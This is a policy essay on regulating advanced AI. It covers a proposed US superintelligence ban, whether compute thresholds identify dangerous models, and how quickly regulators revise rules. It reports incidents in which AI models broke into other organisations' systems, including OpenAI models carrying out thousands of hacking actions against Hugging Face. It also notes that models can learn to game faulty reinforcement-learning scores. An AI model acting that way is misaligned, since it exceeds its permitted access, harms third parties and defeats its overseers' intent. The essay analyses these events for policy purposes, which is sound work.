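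A regulator can avoid some of this drift by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does when it compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools of 2021. A law could also include a top tier that bans all development. And gradual tightening can lead to a ban. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments first agreed to halve production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. But substitutes for those chemicals were becoming available, and AI developers have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

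The sponsors also argue that companies can't be trusted to stop themselves. They cite the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. Sanders's office said companies had promised to pause if their technology became too hard to control, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training for two weeks, though it alone decided how long the pause should last. This supports binding rules of some kind, but a permit that an outside regulator can refuse would also take the decision away from the company.

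A ban also needs a threshold. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the time of the first announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. The announcement of 23 September instead described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions separately cover AI that could disempower humanity. A model that matches skilled people in law, mathematics and programming but exceeds them in few other fields might meet the first definition and not the second. The department would have to decide which domains count and which people to compare the model with, then update its tests as models improve.

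The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the department could start work. The US Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the agency opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A similar delay would stop advanced AI development for about two and a half years, including any medical or safety research that required training more advanced models. Supporters of the bill may consider that a benefit, but the difficulty of setting up a department would determine the length of the delay, rather than evidence about how long a pause should last.

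The bill would also direct the US to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join such an agreement. If he is right, an American ban could leave a foreign developer in the lead. The ban could still delay superintelligence, since the leading developers are American. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. If so, even a few years' delay would be worth a great deal. For someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the lost benefits and the risk of falling behind China would probably matter more.

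## Whether training compute still identifies the models that matter

A law needs a way to pick out the models its duties apply to, and most of the laws in force use training compute. Defenders of compute thresholds have claimed only that the thresholds find the few models worth a closer look, not that they measure risk exactly. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP now does this badly, but the evidence against using compute at all is weaker.

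### The number of models above each threshold

In April 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, listed about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because leading developers rarely publish them.

Kumar and Manning used Epoch's data to forecast the counts up to the end of 2028. They first projected the total computing power that AI would use. One estimate put its growth at 3.4 times a year, while the training compute in Epoch's database had grown 6.3 times a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced growth of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users.

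The next step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the 2023 data, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute, and earlier years showed a similar pattern. Suppose developers use 2 × 10^27 FLOP for training in one year, and the largest run uses a fifth of that, or 4 × 10^26. Models at least a tenth of that size would together use 90% of the total, or 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If they average 1.5 × 10^26 each, there are 12 of them.

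Nobody knows what share the largest run will take, so Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times, varying that share from roughly 5% to 50% along with the other assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
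| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The medians may be too low because Epoch's database leaves out models that few people cite or use. But some models in the forecast would fall outside the EU's rules, for instance because their developers offer them only in China.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. This is a fairly weak test because they fitted the method to data that included those years.

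For a relative threshold at a tenth of the largest run, their forecast holds steady at 14 to 16 models a year, with 90% intervals that run from 6 to 35. It is steady largely because of their assumptions. If every figure in the example above grows fourfold the next year, the top group has four times as much compute and its models are four times as large, so there are again 12 models. Epoch's records show between 7 and 19 such models a year from 2020 to 2023, which gives the forecast some independent support but is still a wide range for a regulator that has to hire staff in advance.

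Secrecy makes it hard to check the forecasts for 2026. The forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP looked reasonable early on, because Epoch had recorded six new ones in two months of early 2025, a pace that would have brought the total to about 55 by the end of that year. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 is more doubtful, because one of the leading developers has since disclosed that most of its new models fall below that threshold.

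### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on the post, he said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. He argued that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of training runs.

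Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, according to a clarification reported by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

No outside auditor has confirmed the figures, and Anthropic has an interest in them because they support the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers that it has proposed since June and make its engineers look good. But McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors. These are reasons to take the claim seriously, but they don't replace an audit.

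Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did exceed 10^26 operations. If he is right, the states' threshold still covers the company's biggest models but misses many of the others. Nesov previously guessed that the Opus 4 models, a smaller line, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but has since lowered his estimate. An error like this can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, and any count of closed models depends on similar guesses.

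The disclosure doesn't show that the forecast of 24 models was wrong. McCandlish said he didn't know his competitors' figures, and if Anthropic is unusually efficient, its competitors may have trained many models above 10^26.

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one large model, but it has to publish release reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose it releases one model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and four trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It has to report only on the first, even if tests show that two of the others are just as good at breaking into computers. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover all five. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence for lowering the threshold or extending the duties to a covered company's other models, but much weaker evidence for abandoning compute thresholds.

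### How fast training is becoming more efficient

How long a lower threshold would last depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and estimates of that vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Closing Window* puts the improvement at a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

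The next table shows how much compute it would take, three years later, to match a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Assumed progress | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

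In the first row, a threshold of 10^25 operations still covers the model after three years. In the last row, a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second could train the model in less than a week, so no sensible compute threshold could cover it.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. A new method may improve a model's programming much more than its prediction of ordinary text, and better training data can be mistaken for a better algorithm. The gains may also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress since 2012 came from switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over an older design grows with compute. When they tested improvements in small models, they found far smaller gains. If this holds for newer methods, developers with little compute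 will catch up more slowly than the headline estimates imply, and compute thresholds will stay useful for longer.

McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. But that wouldn't immediately let everyone train the most capable models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If he's right, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Another threefold gain in efficiency would lower that to about 3.3 × 10^25, which is below the states' threshold but above the EU's.

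A company also has to know about a better method before it can use it. A developer that keeps its methods secret may train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP while its competitors need 2 × 10^26 for the same result. The regulator would then need a threshold low enough to cover the efficient developer's model, even though most models trained with that much compute would still be harmless.

### Capability from reinforcement learning

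Some of the clearest evidence that size is a poor guide to capability comes from a proposal to regulate by another measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that loss is a good research tool but leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

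IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than the more capable o3, so a threshold based on loss would have covered GPT-4.5 first. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released in 2024 and 2025 also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

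These figures measure loss, not compute, so they don't show how well total training compute would have ranked the models. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and a threshold that counted only pre-training compute would probably have singled it out as well. Counting reinforcement learning, as the EU and California do, removes part of the problem. It also removes an incentive Kaplan warns about, which is that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the scoring in reinforcement learning is faulty, a model can learn to get high scores instead of doing what people want.

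Even total training compute may be misleading if a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds much more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. Two models with the same total could then differ widely in capability, depending on how their developers divided compute between the two stages.

### Computing at the time of use

A finished model can also do better, with no additional training compute, when it has more time to work on a problem. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and choose the best.

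Extra computing when a model is used can replace some training compute, but not all of it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and a version that used about 172 times as much computing per puzzle scored 87.5%. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra computing at the time of use could let a small model outperform one 14 times as large on mathematics problems that the small model already solved some of the time. It helped much less on the hardest problems, where a larger model did better.

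The amounts involved are tiny compared with those used in training. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A thousand copies looking for a way into a company's network may succeed where a single copy would fail. If each copy writes a million tokens, together they use 4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/250,000 of the states' threshold.

Regulators could hardly count this computing in advance, since the amount depends on what users do after release. It would be more practical to use training compute to decide which models need testing, and then test those models with as much computing as a determined attacker could afford. Models below the threshold would still go untested.

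A model's developer can also use it at a scale that few customers could pay for. In the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI models, one unreleased, carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly. The techniques were within the reach of most skilled hackers, according to a Politico article quoted in the analysis. The models' performance on a single prompt would have been a poor guide to what they did over several days.

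### California's finding on scope

McCandlish cited the attack as evidence against relying on the 10^26 threshold alone. He said California's review of its AI laws had found that the threshold left incidents like the Hugging Face breach out of scope. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the review with advice from four outside experts, and the governor released it on 18 November 2026.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had already decided that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here could refer to the harm as well as to the model. SB 53's incident rules apply to frontier models, so they exclude incidents involving a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if the law covers the model's developer. A loss of control also generally counts as a critical safety incident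 only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. If California had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, OpenAI might still have had no duty to report the breach.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, but its compute threshold was also 10^26 until 2027, so it would not have covered the OpenAI models either if they were below that number. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

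The review's main recommendations would fix the harm requirement more clearly than the compute threshold. Companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Neither the main proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) nor the longer list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes a replacement for the 10^26 threshold.

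It is therefore unclear how many companies the new duties would cover. The governor promised baseline standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin describes standards for every *large frontier* company. Taken literally, the governor's wording would include a start-up that trains small models for dentists. The Department of Technology's separate report on the definitions, due by 1 January 2027, may give more detail. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), includes the decision about which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

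### Loopholes and their remedies

A more accurate number would still leave gaps in what the law counts, such as with distilled models. Nesov speculates that some of Anthropic's smaller models got part of their ability from training based on Mythos. If so, their low compute totals are a poor measure of how much computing it took to reach that capability. A law could require tests of any model that learns heavily from a covered one, instead of counting the larger model's training.

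Training compute thresholds can also miss modified models, and the vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for them. From 2027, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute limit set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The cost condition would have protected hobbyists and most small companies, whatever compute limit the agency chose.

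FLOP totals also depend on the number format. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise 8-bit numbers, and SB 53 counts an operation on either as one operation. Nesov says that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Two developers could therefore run the same chips at full speed for the same time and report 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 operations, though the second developer's model would not necessarily be more capable. Regulators could weight operations by the length of the numbers, as American export controls already do when measuring chip performance.

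No list of technical fixes will cover every arrangement companies devise. Tax authorities in many countries can disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax, and an AI law could include a similar rule for splitting or relabelling training work. The EU's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP is broader, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to avoid the threshold. Covering all of a company's models, as Anthropic proposes, also removes much of the benefit of keeping one of them small. All of these remedies make the law less predictable or more burdensome for some developers, so lawmakers would have to weigh those drawbacks against the models the remedies bring under the law.

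### Data that would settle the dispute

Neither side can prove its case with published figures. Supporters of compute thresholds mostly rely on older data linking scale to performance, and Anthropic's disclosure doesn't list the compute for each model or match it with test results. A better study would need an audited compute total for every model in a sample, calculated under one accounting rule. Outside evaluators would then run the same tests on every model at several levels of inference compute.

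Suppose evaluators did this for 20 models and found that eight could carry out a serious cyberattack:

| Training compute | Models tested | Able to carry out a serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 4 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 9 | 3 |
| Below 10^25 FLOP | 5 | 1 |

With these results, a threshold of 10^26 would miss half of the dangerous models, while one of 10^25 would miss only one in eight. Compute would still be informative, because two-thirds of the largest models are dangerous but only a fifth of the smallest. If about 40% of the models in every row were dangerous, compute would be useless as a filter at any threshold. A real study would need more than 20 models to tell these two cases apart, and researchers would have to repeat it each year to see whether the link between compute and danger was weakening.

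Some of the data may become available. Under California's plan, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research, and state-licensed evaluators would have full access to the information they need. A company-wide total doesn't show how much compute went into each model, so the state would also have to ask for those figures and have auditors check the answers. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California State Assembly.

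The sample must also include models below the current thresholds. Testing only the models that the law already covers would show how many harmless models it includes but not how many dangerous ones it misses. Developers of models below the thresholds have no duty to report anything, so evaluators could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Evaluators can often estimate the training compute of these models from the number of parameters and training tokens.

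## Whether rules can be revised as fast as AI changes

Better evidence about which models are dangerous helps only if someone uses it to change the rules. Most older regulators have been slow to do this. The American limit on exporting powerful computers is an exception. Officials raised it often, but on weak evidence.

### How often American agencies revise old rules

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that routinely update old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They began with a 1996 survey by two government lawyers and asked officials and others for more examples, which gave them 32 initiatives. An initiative qualified if the government had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and gathered new evidence for that purpose.

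Only five of the 32 qualified: reviews of air quality standards, investigations of aircraft accidents, monitoring of drugs after approval, and two sets of nutrition guidelines, one for people and one for animals. More than half failed an earlier check, usually because the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out. Six of those were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years.

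In other cases, agencies changed rules without new evidence, or gathered evidence and didn't use it. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but staff told the researchers they knew of no rule the agency had changed as a result.

The figure of five out of 32 can't be generalised to all regulation, because the survey was preliminary, covered one country and relied on examples that people happened to mention. The five may also have worked less well than the survey suggests. McCray and colleagues themselves call the drug programme weak, because busy doctors had little reason to report side effects. The nutrition reviews had lost their regular funding and took place only when enough sponsors agreed to pay.

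Officials had understandable reasons for leaving old rules alone. They told the researchers that their budgets barely covered new ones. A rule that may soon change is also harder to enforce, and an agency that reverses itself can look weak. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies often prefer a poor rule to a changing one. Where agencies did revise rules regularly, someone outside had usually required them to.

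Each of the AI laws meets part of the test. California requires a yearly report on its definitions, but the department that writes the report relies largely on other people's evidence. The EU has an AI Office and a scientific panel that can gather evidence, but it sets no deadline for the Commission to reconsider the 10^25 threshold.

### Missed deadlines

A statutory deadline for reviewing rules helps, but agencies often miss it. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, starting in 1980. The agency fell behind, and McCray and colleagues report that it began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. The EPA left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a lawsuit.

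The reviews still produced important changes, both to the limits and to what the EPA measured. The EPA first regulated soot by the total weight of particles in the air. When studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews, so officials had new evidence to consider.

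The EPA has also fallen behind on its eight-year reviews of standards for hazardous pollutants. In 2017 a federal judge ordered it to finish overdue reviews for 20 categories of plant within three years. In 2022 the agency's inspector general was still asking for a plan to deal with the backlog.

European reference documents on the best available techniques have taken longer than the eight years the Commission aims for:

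| Industry | Earlier document | New binding conclusions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 2001 | 2012 | 11 years |
| Oil refining | 2003 | 2014 | 11 years |
| Pig and poultry farming | 2003 | 2017 | 14 years |
| Large power stations | 2006 | 2017 | 11 years |

Some of the delay predates the 2010 directive. But power stations then had four more years to comply with the new conclusions, so some could operate until 2021 under permits based on 2006 techniques. Poland also challenged the conclusions, and in January 2021 an EU court annulled them because governments had voted under the wrong procedure. The court left them in force temporarily, and the Commission adopted them again that November.

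Such a pace would be far too slow for AI models, which developers replace within a year or two, though it may be tolerable for a furnace that lasts for decades.

### The limit on computer exports

The closest precedent for an AI compute threshold is the US limit on exporting powerful computers, which a foreign government could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The US government measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that in 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, so the later figures in the table are for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

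| Date announced or in force | Limit in MTOPS | Time since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military users) | 23 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military users from February 2000) | 42 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (12,500 for military users from August 2000) | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | 7 months |
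| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months |

Presidents Clinton and Bush made these changes through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration (1994) issued the first increase. The seven increases together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold from 1992 to 2002, doubling it about once a year. Congress, by contrast, took eight years to make one change to the Dodd-Frank threshold for banks.

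But the revisions were irregular. Officials had chosen the 1996 levels to last 18 to 24 months, and the next increase came after three and a half years. By then, according to the Arms Control Association, analysts expected hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses to buy computers that exceeded the old limits.

Congress had also slowed part of the process. A 1997 law required companies to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of these countries, and any of four departments could then require a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but only after giving Congress written reasons and waiting six months. In August 2000 he decided to raise it to 28,000, and the increase took effect in February 2001, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Because the waiting period was longer than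 the time between revisions, he had already announced a licence limit of 85,000 by then.

### What the auditors criticised

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly found that officials hadn't justified the increases. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford study that claimed nobody could control the spread of these computers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study lacked evidence for this claim. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) called the January 2001 increase "not adequately justified".

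The most detailed criticism concerns the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. By law, the president had to tell Congress whether foreign companies already sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) concluded that he had addressed only the first point and had done so poorly.

The computer industry had asked for the increase. Its representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and the president's report named ten companies that would make them. When the auditors contacted those companies in May 2002, only one was making them. The Commerce Department had done no formal study of foreign supply because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally.

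The limit doesn't seem to have been much of a burden, either. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. But computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US military's computing needs. Defense officials said the new limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on the computers' military uses.

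The Commerce Department disagreed and said the review had been thorough. The State Department acknowledged gaps, but argued that controls no longer worked because countries could link many ordinary computers together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a linked system was less capable than a single powerful machine.

The United States also acted alone. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated such limits, still had a limit of 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. The group agreed on a higher limit in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching American rule a year later.

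The government took much longer to replace MTOPS. The Stanford researchers had judged it a poor measure in 1995, and by early 2001 GAO and two expert groups had called for dropping it. Commerce replied in 2002 that this would take a new statute. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a different formula in December 2005, and Commerce adopted it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new formula measures performance in weighted teraflops, based on trillions of floating-point operations a second. Over those ten years, presidents had changed the threshold six times.

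Even with the new measure, the president's report again failed to address all three questions fully, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Revisions also slowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security dates the next international agreement on a higher limit to December 2009, but the president didn't report to Congress until February 2011. Obama set the new notification level at 3.0 weighted teraflops.

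An AI regulator could probably revise a compute threshold as often as American presidents revised the export limit. Replacing compute with another measure could take much longer, especially in the EU, where the Commission's power to do so is unclear. All seven revisions to the export limit from 1994 to 2002 were increases that exporters welcomed, so they aren't evidence that officials would lower a threshold as quickly, since the companies it would newly cover are likely to object.

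### Delays in Europe's AI rules

The EU's political negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. In July 2025, the news article *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans to change the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to relieve their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

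*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. The same threshold was still in the Act at the end of July. Part of the difficulty may be that people who agree a threshold is out of date can disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

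American lawmakers haven't updated the threshold of 10^26 operations either. California, New York and Illinois could each have set a different one when they wrote their laws, but all three kept the number from President Biden's 2023 order.

Europe has also been late with technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Companies therefore faced duties from August 2026 without the standards that would tell them in detail how to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late standards and delays in setting up national supervision as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

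The EU AI Act amendments postponed the duties for two groups of AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The duties for general-purpose models, including those in the higher tier, did not change.

Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, said the postponement was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, however, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement has only given the EU more time.

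The postponement is also evidence that the EU can act quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and after votes in both Parliament and the Council it became law eight months later, just before the old deadline. Since August 2024, the Commission has been able to change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, but it hadn't done so by the end of July 2026. A fixed deadline and pressure from companies seem to have mattered more than the length of the procedure.

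### How much AI changes between reviews

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can do. Researchers estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task, then find the length at which a model succeeds at a set rate, such as half the time. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both put the doubling time at about four months. If that continues, the length grows over a given number of months by:

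growth = 2^(months / 4)

The length of tasks that models can do therefore doubles three times between yearly reviews and six times between reviews held every two years. If a model could do one-hour tasks at the start, its successors would do eight-hour tasks after one year and 64-hour tasks after two. The last column of the table uses a longer doubling time of seven months, which is about the average METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

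| Delay | Doublings at four months each | Growth | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 19 months | 4.75 | 27 times | 6.6 times |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times | 11 times |

After the European Commission finishes preparing a delegated act, Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. In California, an ordinary bill based on the report from the state's first public consultation could take effect in January 2028, nineteen months after the consultation's end date of 1 June 2026. The delay is therefore longer than the interval between reviews, because officials also need time to study the evidence and lawmakers need time to act.

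Over eight years, the formula gives 24 doublings, which would turn a one-hour task into more than 8,000 years of full-time work. The trend is too short and uncertain to plan around a projection that long.

Task length also measures how much models have changed, which is different from how much more dangerous they have become. Suppose the best model can do one-hour tasks today and eight-hour tasks in a year. If a serious cyberattack takes 40 hours of skilled work, it will still be well beyond models after a year, but at the same growth rate they will be able to carry it out by the end of the second. If the attack takes only five hours, they will be able to carry it out in about nine months, before the first yearly review.

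Researchers estimate these lengths mostly from software tasks, which are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. The harm also depends on safeguards and on how well defenders use the same models.

Many duties go out of date much more slowly than this. A duty to encrypt model weights or to report an incident within 15 days will probably make as much sense after six doublings as before. Thresholds, capability tests and required levels of protection need the fastest revision, and a law can treat them separately.

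### Ways to revise faster

Legislators can reduce the delay in several ways, but most make it harder for companies to plan. For example, a company starts work in January 2028 on a model that will use 6 × 10^25 FLOP and expects to finish in March 2029. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP when work starts, so the law doesn't cover the model.

**Automatic indexing** changes the threshold by a formula written into the law. If the threshold falls to a third of its value every January, it will be 3.3 × 10^25 when the company finishes. The company can work this out on the first day and budget for the extra duties, so indexing hardly reduces predictability.

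The risk is that the formula will be wrong. Suppose Congress had ordered in 1994 that the computer export limit of 1,500 MTOPS should double every 18 months, roughly in line with the usual forecast for chips. By July 1999 the limit would have been about 18,000, while the actual limit for civilian users was still 7,000. By January 2002 it would have been about 58,000, but the president chose 190,000. Exporters would have avoided the long wait in the late 1990s, and lobbying would have had less effect on the final jump. But the formula would also have kept doubling a limit based on a measure that experts considered useless.

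Expiry dates force a decision because a rule lapses unless someone renews it. A company might know that a threshold expires in December 2028 but not what will replace it. It would have to plan for several outcomes, and its investors might hold off until then.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will revise a law. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the limits on computer exports, lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001 because Congress couldn't agree on a new one. Presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, and Congress passed a full replacement only in 2018.

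Much depends on what happens when a threshold expires before the regulator has revised it. If the threshold disappears, companies that dislike it gain from delay. If it automatically falls to a third of its old value, those companies have a reason to help the regulator finish its review. The automatic cut is also safer, because a deadlock would leave the public with more protection rather than none.

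**Event triggers** start a review after a specific event, such as an accident. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate any civil aircraft accident. McCray and colleagues report that the board had made well over 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and that authorities had carried out more than 80% of them. Congress made the board independent of the transport department after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics charged that officials had resisted the board's advice.

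An AI law could similarly require a decision within 60 days if two models below the threshold pass an agreed test for dangerous hacking skills. The company could read the test and follow other developers' results, so it would have some warning but wouldn't know the date. A trigger also works only if someone checks whether it has been met, and nobody is required to test models below the threshold today. If the trigger is an accident rather than a test result, at least one accident has to happen before a decision is required.

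The European Commission originally proposed that the EU's duties for high-risk AI start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline if they never were. This would have tied the duties to the availability of the tools for meeting them, but companies could not have known the start date in advance. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Ireland had preferred these for legal certainty, according to comments that the Council of the EU collected from governments in February 2026.

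**Interim rules** take effect before the agency collects comments and corrects mistakes. They are the fastest option and the least predictable. The company could learn without warning in February 2029, a month before it finishes training, that the threshold is now 10^25.

The US used this method for its limits on exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its leading chip with slower connections to other chips, which put it just below one of the limits. About a year after setting the limits, the government dropped the one on connection speed and relied on other measures of performance, a change that took ten years for MTOPS. But Nvidia had legally sold the modified chips in the meantime, and it could then no longer sell them to Chinese customers, even though it had designed them to comply with the rule.

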